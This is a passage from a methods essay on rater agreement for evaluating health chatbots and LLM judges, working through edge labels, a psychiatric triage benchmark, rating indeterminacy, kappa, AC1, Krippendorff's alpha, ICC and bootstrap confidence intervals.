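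A gate also has to turn the shares back into a decision. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Civil Comments, a dataset whose creators classed an online comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. The paper treats the cut-off as a policy decision. A company that fears missing emergencies might reasonably require a referral if at least 30% of clinicians would refer. Under that rule, a message with two votes for "refer" and three for "answer" is labelled "refer", against the majority.

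#### Edge labels and double standards

An edge label accepts either of two answers that qualified people gave, so a system is not penalised for choosing one of them. It needs a scale with at least three labels. If the only labels are "answer" and "refer", an edge label accepts every reply, so the case no longer tests the system but still adds to its number of correct replies. Even on a longer scale, an edge label can hide an important distinction, such as whether someone should go to hospital now or see a doctor within two days.

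Another way to handle ambiguous cases is to label them twice under different standards. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, had experts mark records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe and flag the ambiguous ones. The researchers then re-evaluated the flagged records under a strict standard and again under a lenient one. This gave them two versions of a test set of 1,476 records that differ only in those labels. They used both versions to score language models as judges of safety:

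| Model used as the judge | Accuracy, strict labels | Accuracy, lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.0% | 82.6% |

Claude leads by about 15 points under the strict labels and trails by about 8 under the lenient ones. If Gemini gave the same verdicts both times, at least 15% of the records must have different labels under the two standards, because Gemini's accuracy couldn't otherwise have changed so much.

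The models received the same general instructions for both versions, so they were not told the standard they were scored against. Luo and colleagues' system retrieves similar records, along with reasoning that explains their labels under the standard being applied. With this system, Gemini reached about 91% on both versions. Much of its original error on the strict version may therefore have come from applying too lenient a standard.

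With two sets of labels, a reader can see how much a result depends on the standard, but not which standard a company should use. Because a judge may pass under one and fail under the other, someone should choose the standard before seeing the scores.

### Fifty clinicians and 112 psychiatric cases

The psychiatric triage study shows what an edge-label rule does to a whole benchmark, because it has two sets of labels for the same cases. It tested 15 chatbots on 112 vignettes, or short case descriptions, at four levels of urgency:

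- **A:** self-care or an appointment already booked
- **B:** an assessment within a week
- **C:** an assessment within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** emergency care now

Two consultant psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression in a parent whose children may be in danger. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote one vignette at each of four levels, and a separate call to the same model reviewed each vignette. One of the psychiatrists then checked all 112 vignettes and excluded none. The level GPT-5.4 was asked to write for became the prespecified label.

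To get an independent reference, the researchers recruited 50 clinicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and checked their medical licences. Each vignette received 5 to 8 ratings, for a total of 664 across all vignettes. The clinicians worked alone, with no discussion or adjudication. On average, 63.1% of the pairs of clinicians who rated a vignette chose the same level, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.502.

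The researchers turned these ratings into labels with a fixed rule:

| Label type | Rule | Vignettes | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | At least 75% of ratings on one level | 62 | 18 A, 6 B, 9 C, 29 D |
| Edge | Not clear, but all ratings except at most one on two neighbouring levels | 48 | 14 A/B, 19 B/C, 15 C/D |
| Unclear | Neither | 2 | Left out of this analysis |

The breakdown of the edge labels follows from the chatbots' published scores. The clinicians disagreed a good deal, but mostly between neighbouring levels, so only two vignettes were left without a label.

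Under the 75% threshold, one additional rating can change the label. If four of five clinicians choose D and one chooses C, the label is a clear D. If a sixth clinician also chooses C, the share choosing D falls to 67% and the label becomes C/D. A chatbot that recommends care within 48 hours would then count as correct rather than as having missed an emergency.

The edge labels also made it impossible to tell the chatbots apart on the 15 C/D vignettes, because all 15 chatbots always chose C or D and so scored 100%. Equal scores may be fairest when clinicians are split, but they don't show whether sending such a patient to hospital is better or worse than suggesting an appointment within two days.

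The labels for vignettes written for level B were the least secure. The clinicians gave a clear label to only 11 of the 28, and 5 of those 11 were labeled C. Part of the chatbots' poor accuracy at level B (19.6% under the prespecified labels) may therefore be due to the labels. When scored against the clinicians' labels on the clear vignettes, the chatbots were still least accurate at level B, at 28.9%.

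#### Why missed emergencies rose from 23 to 35

Under the prespecified labels, the chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. Under the clinicians' clear labels, they missed 35 of 430, or 8.1%. The replies were the same. The two references disagree about which vignettes are emergencies, and the published totals allow us to separate the groups:

| Who called the vignette an emergency | Vignettes | Chatbot replies | Missed |
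|---|---|---|---|
| Both references | 24 | 355 | 17 (4.8%) |
| Prespecified label only | 4 | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| Clinicians only | 5 | 75 | 18 (24%) |

Every missed emergency was a reply at level C. The five vignettes that only the clinicians called emergencies were almost certainly written as level C, because the clinicians' clear labels differed from the prespecified ones mainly by moving B to C and C to D. On those five, 18 level C replies were correct under the prespecified labels but counted as missed emergencies under the clinicians' labels. Six misses disappeared on the four vignettes that lost their emergency label, so the total number of missed emergencies rose from 23 to 35 (23 − 6 + 18).

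Some of the misses count as misses under either reference. Seven of the 23 came from one vignette about a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. The four vignettes that were emergencies only under the prespecified labels account for only six misses in total, so this one must be among the 24 on which both references agreed. Some chatbots that chose level C for it gave the absence of a suicide plan as a reason.

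The choice of reference labels could change which chatbots pass a gate. If a company required a chatbot to recognise at least 90% of emergencies, 13 of the 15 chatbots would pass under the prespecified labels, but only 9 would under the clinicians' labels. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, recognised 26 of 28 emergencies by the prespecified labels (93%) and 24 of 29 by the clinicians' (83%). With so few emergencies per chatbot, one vignette can decide the outcome. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 26 of 29 by the clinicians' labels and would have passed with one more.

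The clinicians' labels also made the chatbots look less overcautious. On the vignettes with clear labels, the share of replies counted as too urgent fell from 36.1% to 23.1%. The clinicians rated some cases as more urgent than GPT-5.4 had been asked to make them, so by their labels fewer urgent replies were excessive and more of the less urgent replies were dangerous.

Neither reference is clearly better. The prespecified labels record what a language model's text was meant to convey, with a check by one psychiatrist. The clinicians' labels come from 50 people who worked independently, but little is known about their expertise. Only 12 have a specialty on record, and one of those is a psychiatrist. The clinicians spent about 1.7 minutes on each vignette and read only a summary of the case, whereas the chatbots received a message, typically over 500 words long, with all the facts relevant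 to the case's urgency.

Nine vignettes account for the whole difference in missed emergencies. Several psychiatrists with emergency experience could rate the full messages for those nine in an afternoon, without seeing either label. Their ratings would be a better basis for choosing between the labels than another round with raters of unknown specialty.

### Forced choices and reasonable answers

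The edge rule in the triage study treats a split between C and D as a sign that both answers are acceptable, but nobody asked the clinicians whether both were. Three may have chosen D because they thought a two-day wait was dangerous, and the other three may have chosen C because they thought an emergency visit would do harm. Or all six may have found both answers acceptable and picked one because the form required it.

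The revised version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a rater may find more than one answer correct or reasonable. It compares forced choice, in which each rater picks one label, with response sets, in which each rater marks every label that would be reasonable.

Suppose ten clinicians label two messages for the chatbot company:

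| | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Think only "refer" is reasonable | 6 | 2 |
| Think only "answer" is reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Think both are reasonable | 0 | 8 |
| **Forced choice: "refer" / "answer"** | **6 / 4** | **6 / 4** |
| Would accept a referral | 6 | 10 |
| Would accept an answer | 4 | 8 |

On message 2, the eight clinicians who accept both labels split evenly when they have to choose one, so four join the two who accept only "refer". Both messages therefore have the same forced-choice split, 60% to 40% in favor of "refer", and a majority vote gives them the same label. But six of the ten clinicians think a chatbot would be wrong to answer message 1, while only two would object if it answered message 2.

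In symbols, let *r* be the share of raters who accept only "refer", *b* the share who accept both labels, and *f* the share of that second group who pick "refer" when forced. Without slips, the share of "refer" votes is

*r* + *f* × *b*.

This is 0.6 + 0 for message 1 and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 for message 2, so both come to 0.6. Forced-choice data contain only the total, so an evaluator can't recover *r* and *b* without knowing how raters choose between labels they find equally reasonable. More clinicians would make the 60% more precise but would not separate *r* from *b*. The full model in the paper's earlier version also includes slips, where a rater overlooks a label they would accept on a careful reading.

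The same ambiguity affects the choice of an automated judge. Suppose two judges both label message 2 "refer", but one rates either label as acceptable and always picks "refer" when forced to choose, while the other rates "answer" as wrong. They score the same against the clinicians' forced choices. If the company then uses them to flag unacceptable chatbot replies, the second judge will reject every answer to messages like this one, although eight of ten clinicians would have accepted an answer.

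Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse in their later work than judges chosen with response sets. The loss on a typical task could be much smaller. An earlier version of the paper reported 34%, but from only five models and one dataset. In that version, the judges' later work was deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many outputs had a property such as toxicity.

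The model in the earlier version assumes that all raters have the same slip rates and the same habits when two labels seem reasonable. This probably does not hold for clinicians, since some will refer whenever they are unsure. Most existing datasets contain only forced choices, so applying the method to them requires estimating the missing response sets. Collecting response sets directly removes the need for that estimate, but a rater who can mark both labels may do so to avoid a difficult decision.

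The missed-dose rubric already collects something similar through its "default used" box, which records that the clinician hesitated. But hesitating is different from accepting both labels, since a clinician can be certain that one label is wrong without knowing which. Asking "Would another label also be acceptable here?" would distinguish the two. The company could ask every clinician this question on a sample of messages and use the answers to decide which split votes deserve an edge label.

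## Measures of agreement and what each assumes

The chatbot company can use any of several formulas to measure agreement between its clinicians' original labels. These formulas can produce very different values from the same ratings because they assume different rates of agreement by chance. The differences are largest when one label is rare, which is often true of the labels that matter most for safety, such as "emergency" or "refer".

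Suppose two clinicians label two batches of 200 messages. The company filled the first batch with messages that looked urgent and drew the second from ordinary traffic. In each batch the clinicians disagree on 20 messages:

| | Urgent-looking batch | Ordinary batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "refer" | 90 | 5 |
| Only clinician A chooses "refer" | 10 | 10 |
| Only clinician B chooses "refer" | 10 | 10 |
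| Both choose "answer" | 90 | 175 |

### Observed agreement and agreement on one label

Observed agreement is the share of messages on which the labels match:

*P* = (both "refer" + both "answer") / all messages.

It is 180 of 200, or 0.90, in both batches.

Agreement specific to a label counts only the messages on which at least one clinician used that label:

agreement on "refer" = 2 × both "refer" / (A's "refer" labels + B's "refer" labels).

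In the urgent-looking batch this is 180/200, or 0.90. In the ordinary batch it is 10/30, or 0.33, so a "refer" label picked at random from the 30 has a one in three chance that the other clinician also chose "refer". Agreement on "answer" in the same batch is 350/370, or 0.95. In machine learning, the same calculation is called the F1 score.

### Three allowances for chance

Two people who labelled messages by rolling dice would still match on some of them. Chance-corrected coefficients try to remove this luck, and many have the form

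coefficient = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *E* is the agreement that a chance model predicts. As before, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The main difference between the coefficients is how they calculate *E*.

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. He calculated chance agreement, *E*, as if each rater had used every label as often as they really did, but without looking at the cases. *E* is found by multiplying the two raters' rates of use for each label, then adding the results. Both clinicians refer half of the urgent-looking batch, so *E* = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. In the ordinary batch both refer 7.5%, so *E* = 0.075 × 0.075 + 0.925 × 0.925 = 0.861 and kappa is 0.28.

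Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. For two labels, it sets *E* to 0.5 regardless of how often the raters used each one, so it equals 2*P* − 1, which is 0.80 in both batches. PABAK therefore adds no information beyond observed agreement. The version for *q* equally likely labels sets *E* to 1/*q* and is also called Bennett's *S* or the G-index.

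Gwet's AC1 defines lucky agreement differently. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that raters know the right label for most cases and guess the rest, so an agreement is lucky only if at least one rater guessed. A guess between two labels matches the other rater's label half the time, so *E* is half the share of cases on which at least one rater guessed.

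Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "refer" labels. This quantity is 1 when both labels are equally common, as they would be if everyone guessed, and 0 when the raters use only one label. The result is

*E* = 2π(1 − π).

In the ordinary batch π is 0.075, so *E* is 0.139 and AC1 is 0.88. With more than two labels, *E* is the sum of π(1 − π) over the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) points out that *E* cannot exceed 0.5.

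| Measure | Urgent-looking batch | Ordinary batch |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on "refer" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on "answer" | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

### The prevalence paradox

The table shows the first of two paradoxes that Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described in *High agreement but low kappa*. The clinicians disagree on 20 messages in each batch, but kappa falls from 0.80 in the first batch to 0.28 in the second because "refer" is rare in the second.

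Each clinician refers 15 messages in the ordinary batch, so they can disagree on at most 30 and must agree on at least 85%. If they labelled independently at the same rates, they would agree on about 86%. Their actual agreement of 90% is only 28% of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.28.

The second paradox concerns raters who use a label at different rates. Suppose clinician A had made all 20 of the lone referrals, so that A refers 25 messages and B refers 5. Observed agreement is still 90%, but kappa rises slightly, to 0.30, even though the clinicians now clearly have different thresholds. Kappa rises because Cohen's formula gives a lower chance agreement when raters use a label at different rates, so the same 90% exceeds chance by more. This is a better reason to distrust kappa than the first paradox, though the effect here is small.

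### The dispute over AC1

Gwet thinks kappa's chance model fails when a label is very rare or very common. He shows that if raters are equally accurate on both labels, observed agreement doesn't depend on how common the trait is, but kappa drops to zero as the trait disappears, however accurate the raters are. In one of his examples, two raters classify 125 people as plus or minus and agree on 118 of them, yet Scott's pi, which is closely related to kappa, is −0.03. He considers this result contrary to intuition.

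Other researchers have taken up the argument. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compared the two coefficients on personality-disorder diagnoses of 67 patients, citing "well documented statistical problems" with kappa. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of marks in milk teeth, warns that a dominant category can leave reliability "artificially and substantially reduced". The researchers chose AC1 for that reason, though they also reported a kappa.

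Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that AC1 measures something different from kappa. AC1 uses 2π(1 − π) as its correction for chance agreement, but if two raters label independently and both use "refer" with probability π, this is the probability that they disagree. As a label becomes rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 subtracts less for it. In their most extreme example, two raters each give 90% positive labels and disagree as often as those rates allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

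The ordinary batch shows the same problem. If each clinician had referred 7.5% of the messages at random, AC1 would have been about 0.84, compared with the 0.88 they actually scored.

Gwet could answer that chance agreement should not be modeled as a lottery, and this objection has some merit. Clinicians don't need luck to label "What is cholesterol?" correctly, so most of the 175 joint "answer" labels are surely not accidents. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has some separate use, but they argue that Gwet's evidence of lower bias is circular, because he measured bias against a true value defined within his own framework.

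To see what a high AC1 would mean, suppose Gwet's model is exactly right and both clinicians guess equally often. A case with a guess ends in disagreement half the time, so 10% disagreement means that at least one clinician guessed on 20% of the messages. Each clinician must then have guessed on about 10.6%, or 21 messages, and labeled about half of those "refer". Very few of these messages would really need a referral, so about 10 of each clinician's 15 "refer" labels would be wrong.

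Gwet defines true reliability as the share of cases that both raters labelled with certainty, after removing lucky agreements. Here that is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, so AC1's 0.88 is a close estimate by that definition, even though two-thirds of the "refer" labels are mistakes. A company could use AC1 to check whether its clinicians label typical messages consistently, but not whether they recognise the same referrals.

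Gwet's example of the 125 people has the same weakness. Its AC1 is 0.94, even though the two raters gave seven negative labels between them and never agreed on one.

### A rare and dangerous label

Kappa has a close connection with label-specific agreement that the word "artefact" hides. Call agreement on a label *s* and the average share of that label *p*. When both raters use the label equally often,

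kappa = (*s* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

In the ordinary batch, kappa is (0.33 − 0.075) / 0.925, or 0.28. This is the agreement on "refer", 0.33, corrected for the 0.075 that independent raters would reach by chance. For a rare label, this chance agreement, *p*, is close to zero, so kappa nearly equals the uncorrected agreement on that label. The low kappa therefore correctly indicated poor agreement on referrals, but it describes the "answer" labels poorly, since agreement on those was 0.95.

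Label-specific agreement is easier to explain to the people who run the gate, and it is calculated separately for each label. It doesn't correct for chance, so it should be reported with the label's frequency. An agreement of 0.33 would be poor for a label that raters used half the time, because chance alone would produce about 0.5.

Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) report a real case with an even rarer label in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*. They trained a small model to decide which studies belonged in a literature review, then compared its decisions with human decisions on 8,277 titles and abstracts. People had marked only 34 of these "include".

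| Measure | Model against human |
|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 86.4% |
| AC1 | 0.84 |
| PABAK | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.045 |
| Agreement on "include" | 5% |

The model and the humans hardly agree on "include", the label that matters, although Yamoah and colleagues describe the AC1 as strong. The model marked about 1,150 items "include", and people had chosen only 31 of them.

The model may still be useful despite the 5%. It found 31 of the 34 included studies, and nearly all its errors were unnecessary inclusions, which someone would remove when reading the full text. Label-specific agreement stays the same if two raters' totals are swapped, so it can't show whether a model includes too much or misses too much. For a dangerous label, the company should also look at the two kinds of disagreement separately, since it will rarely consider them equally serious.

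### Two physicians and 194 tags

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used GPT-5.2 to tag health questions by risk, by the user's aim and by topic. Two physicians checked the tags on 80 HealthBench questions by scoring how reasonable each tag was from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counted as reasonable.

Both physicians judged the same tag reasonable 92% to 95% of the time, but kappa was only 0.00 to 0.18. Rajkomar and colleagues attribute this to the kappa paradox and write that the pattern "reflects genuine consensus, not measurement noise". They add that the physicians disagreed only over borderline scores, such as 3 against 4.

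Their published percentages convert back into counts:

| | Risk | User's aim | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags scored by both physicians | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| Both judged it reasonable | 60 | 59 | 64 |
| Only one judged it reasonable | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither judged it reasonable | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores more than one point apart | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The physicians agreed that most tags were acceptable, and both approved 183 of the 194. This is also the most important claim for the study, since its purpose was to show that the tags were good enough to use.

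The physicians showed no sign of consensus about which tags were bad. They gave 12 unfavourable judgements between them, and only one tag received two of them. Agreement on "not reasonable" is therefore 2 in 12, or 17%.

The counts also contradict the description of the disagreements. Two scores of 4 or 5 can't be more than one point apart, so a gap of two points or more means at least one physician rejected the tag. For risk and topic, all eight disagreements were by two points or more, such as 5 against 3. At most one of the ten disagreements in the table could have been 3 against 4.

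These figures also mostly reflect the easier tags, because the scores cover only tags on which GPT-5.2 and a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, had agreed. The models disagreed on 12 to 18 questions for each kind of tag, and for those the physicians compared the two models' tags instead.

Kappa calculated from the counts in the table is zero or slightly negative for risk and topic, and about 0.49 for the user's aim. The published maximum of 0.18 must come from a different calculation, perhaps on the five-point scores. The difference between 0 and 0.49 depends on a single tag that both physicians rejected, so neither value is much evidence of how well they can recognise a bad tag. To measure that, the researchers would have to include tags known to be wrong.

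### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who label the same items. Joseph Fleiss published a version for larger groups in 1971. For each item it takes the share of rater pairs that match. If three of five clinicians choose "refer" and two choose "answer", four of the ten possible pairs match, so the item scores 0.4. *P* is the average of these scores. *E* adds the squares of the labels' overall shares:

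*E* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … ,

where *p*₁ is the share of all ratings that carry the first label, and so on.

Fleiss' kappa avoids the second paradox because it pools everyone's ratings. It stays at 0.28 when clinician A makes all 20 lone referrals in the ordinary batch. The original formula needs the same number of ratings on every item, though different people may supply them. The psychiatric triage study had 5 to 8 ratings per vignette, so it must have used an extended version.

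Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings. It compares the pairs of ratings each item has, so it leaves out items with only one rating. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that with complete data and two labels, alpha's expected disagreement is 2π(1 − π) × *M* / (*M* − 1), where *M* is the total number of ratings and *M* / (*M* − 1) is a small-sample adjustment. In the ordinary batch, which has 400 ratings, alpha is 0.281 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.279.

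The formulas for alpha and Cohen's kappa can give different values for two raters with complete data, although James describes the measures as mathematically equivalent in that case. When the 20 disagreements all go one way, Cohen's kappa is 0.30 and alpha stays at 0.28. The gap can be much larger if one rater uses a label far more often than the other.

Adding raters to a coefficient helps only if they are independent. Yamoah and colleagues ran their model three times and got the same labels each time. They then calculated Fleiss' kappa for four "raters", the human and the three runs. It was 0.60, compared with a kappa of 0.045 for the human and one run, because half of the six rater pairs compared identical runs of the model.

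#### Rubrics with many yes-or-no items

Overall agreement can be high even when raters disagree on the difficult questions, if most of a rubric's questions about each conversation nearly always get the answer "no". Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck. People may dispute which animal they see, but they will all agree that it isn't a horse, so adding more irrelevant animals to the form raises overall agreement.

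Suppose the company adds nine harm categories to the ordinary batch, and neither clinician ever uses one. Observed agreement over all ten questions rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and AC1 also rises to 0.99, although the clinicians agree on referrals no more often than before. Pooled kappa stays at 0.28 because it gives unused categories zero weight.

Shared "no" answers can still be valuable. Menzner and Leidner mention aircraft engineers who work through a checklist of possible defects, where an empty box means that someone looked for that defect and didn't find it. The same applies to a safety rubric only if the raters considered each item. Either way, a separate agreement figure for each item is safer than one for the whole form.

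### The kappa implied by HealthBench

The kappa of a little under 0.4 given earlier for HealthBench can be worked out from two published rates. Borgohain and Mariathas give an average pairwise disagreement of about 22%, and 77% of the physicians' judgements were passes. Two physicians who passed 77% of responses at random would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%. This gives

kappa ≈ 1 − 0.22 / 0.354 = 0.38.

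Using the 22.5% share of cases with any disagreement gives 0.36, so about 0.37 is as precise as the published figures allow. The calculation treats all physicians as interchangeable, applies one pass rate to all 34 criteria, and combines averages that weight the cases slightly differently.

Using a single pass rate for all criteria probably overstates how far the physicians' agreement exceeds chance. Some criteria are much easier to pass than others, so two physicians who knew only which criterion they were applying would match more often than a single pass rate implies. Differences between criteria account for 0.0286 of the 0.1807 variance in the labels. If the chance model includes them, expected disagreement falls to about 30.4% and kappa to about 0.28. This estimate is rougher, but it comes closer to measuring what matters for a benchmark, which is whether physicians can tell a good response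 from a bad one under the same criterion.

The same 22% disagreement would give a PABAK of 0.56 and an AC1 of 0.66. A paper could accurately report any of these figures, so Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results.

### Ordered labels

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "self-care" and "see someone within a week" as heavily as one between "self-care" and "emergency". Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives larger disagreements more weight:

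weighted kappa = 1 − observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement.

With linear weights, a two-level disagreement counts twice as much as a one-level disagreement, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. Krippendorff's alpha can use the same distances for larger groups of raters, and AC1 has a weighted version called AC2.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is meant for numerical scores, such as quality ratings from 1 to 6. It divides the variation in scores into parts that come from real differences between items, from lenient or strict raters, and from everything else:

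ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance).

This form of the ICC measures absolute agreement when the raters are a sample from a larger pool. Another form measures only consistency and leaves out the rater variance. If one clinician scores every reply a point higher than the other, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is lower. Evaluators who compare scores with a fixed pass mark need the absolute-agreement form, since a lenient rater will pass more replies.

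An ICC can also describe one rater's score or the average of several. If *r* is the single-rater value, the average of *k* raters has an ICC of

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

The best single-rater value in the diabetes study mentioned earlier was 0.324, which rises to 0.59 for the mean of three clinicians. The larger figure applies when the reference score is that mean, but not if the project later has one clinician score each reply.

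| Measure | Raters | Missing ratings | Ordered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | Two, or all pairs in a group | Uses the pairs that exist | Only if near misses count |
| Label-specific agreement | Two, or all pairs in a group | Uses the pairs that exist | One figure for each label |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Drops incomplete items | No |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Drops incomplete items | Yes |
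| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, the same number per item | Needs an extended version | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes, with a suitable distance |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Depends on the model | Numerical scores |
| PABAK | Two | Drops incomplete items | No |
| AC1 | Two or more | Needs an extended version | AC2 |

### When one step crosses a safety line

Many studies of ordered ratings report how often raters came within one point of each other. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports this for ratings of two AI tools that question emergency patients. One uses a prompted language model throughout, and the other combines fixed questions and a statistical model with text from a language model. Two critical care clinicians scored both tools' output for 40 cases from 1 to 6 on 13 qualities, such as clarity and whether the tool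 had asked enough questions.

| | Exact agreement | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 67.9% | 98.5% |
| Tool with fixed questions | 48.7% | 88.8% |

A one-point difference matters little here because the study averaged the two scores, so a 4 and a 5 for clarity became 4.5. The clinicians discussed only gaps of three points or more, which occurred in 21 of 1,040 ratings.

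But near-agreement can also happen by chance. Two people picking scores from 1 to 6 at random would come within one point 44% of the time. The prompted model's scores averaged 5.75, so most must have been 5 or 6, and any two such scores are within a point. Its 98.5% near-agreement may reflect high scores more than a shared ability to tell good output from bad.

A within-one-level standard is too lenient for levels of urgency. In a separate test, Heerschap and colleagues compared the tools with the urgency levels that triage nurses had recorded for 10,030 patients. The nurses used the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (least urgent). The prompted model rated 67.1% of the level 1 patients as less urgent than the nurses did. It was off by two or more levels for only 1.9%, so a within-one-level standard would count it as agreeing with the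 nurses on 98% of the level 1 patients.

Some of these differences may not be the tool's mistakes, because the nurses could see the patients and measure their vital signs. Heerschap and colleagues still used an asymmetrical standard, accepting a level one step more urgent than the nurse's but counting every less urgent level as undertriage. By this measure, the prompted model's level was acceptable for 86.1% of all patients, while it matched the nurse's exactly for 57.5%.

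A one-step disagreement matters for safety when the two levels lead to different care and the delay could harm someone. Weighted kappa doesn't show where on the scale the disagreements occur. Suppose two clinicians sort 200 cases into the four levels of the psychiatric triage study. Each uses every level 50 times, and they disagree on 20 cases by a single step, ten in each direction. If all 20 disagreements are between self-care and an assessment within a week, the clinicians agree completely on which cases are emergencies. If all 20 are between an assessment within 48 hours and emergency care now, they agree on only 80% of the cases that each rates as an emergency. Kappa with quadratic weights is 0.96 in both situations.

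## How certain an agreement figure is

Clinicians who agree on 27 of 30 messages have an observed agreement of 90%, and so do clinicians who agree on 180 of 200. The larger sample is much better evidence of how often they would agree on further messages. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion *p* of *n* independent cases, the Wilson interval is

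(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. It runs from 0.74 to 0.97 for 27 of 30, and from 0.85 to 0.93 for 180 of 200. The clinicians with 30 messages might disagree on one message in four or on one in thirty.

The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly when the sample is small and agreement is high. If raters agree on 27 of 30 items, its upper limit is above 100%. If they agree on all 30, its interval has no width, as if perfect agreement were certain, while Wilson's interval runs from 89% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) raises the same objection to using this formula in small evaluations of language models.

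### The bootstrap for kappa

Kappa isn't a simple proportion, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply to it. The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing from the cases already labelled. The company would pick 200 messages at random from its 200, putting each one back before the next pick, so that some messages appear more than once and others not at all. Each message would keep both clinicians' labels. The company would then calculate kappa for the new set, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the kappa values.

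For the two batches in the previous section, the intervals are roughly:

| | Agreement | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent-looking batch | 90% | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Ordinary batch | 90% | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.50 |

Both batches have 200 messages and 20 disagreements, but the interval for the ordinary batch is almost three times as wide. Kappa depends mostly on the messages that at least one person labeled "refer", and the ordinary batch has only 25 of them. Another 200 ordinary messages would add only about 25 more.

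Statistical software can give unreliable confidence intervals for agreement figures. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested 95% intervals for Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha on simulated ratings. Intervals from a standard bootstrap, which resamples whole cases, contained the true value close to 95% of the time, especially with 200 cases. Those from the standard large-sample formula for Fleiss' kappa contained it too rarely, even with 1,000 cases. Krippendorff's own bootstrap procedure, which common statistical packages offer, produced intervals that contained it only about 60% of the time with 100 cases. This procedure resamples pairs of ratings, so it doesn't account for the relationship between ratings of the same case.

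### Cases that belong together

Disagreements also tend to cluster within a conversation. If two clinicians disagree about whether a user is joking about an overdose, they will probably disagree on that user's next three messages too, so the four disagreements are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, describes a clustered bootstrap for such data. It draws whole conversations at random and keeps every message in each one. In her simulations, ignoring the clusters understated the uncertainty. When the cases in a cluster were more than moderately alike, tests that ignored the clusters far too often found differences between kappas where none existed.

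The design effect, 1 + *r*(*m* − 1), is a rough guide to the loss of information, where *m* is the number of messages per conversation and *r* measures how alike messages in the same conversation are. Suppose the company's 200 messages come from 50 conversations of four messages each, and *r* is 0.3 for whether the clinicians agree. The design effect is then 1.9, so the 200 messages give about as much information as 105 independent ones. The interval for 90% agreement widens from 0.85–0.93 to about 0.83–0.94.

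The right choice of cluster is not always obvious. *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* (Çögenli, 2026) tested five AI assistants on workplace problems such as overwork and bullying. Two raters scored 240 answers from 60 conversations on a three-point scale. Linear weighted kappa was 0.36, and resampling by conversation gave an interval of 0.27 to 0.47.

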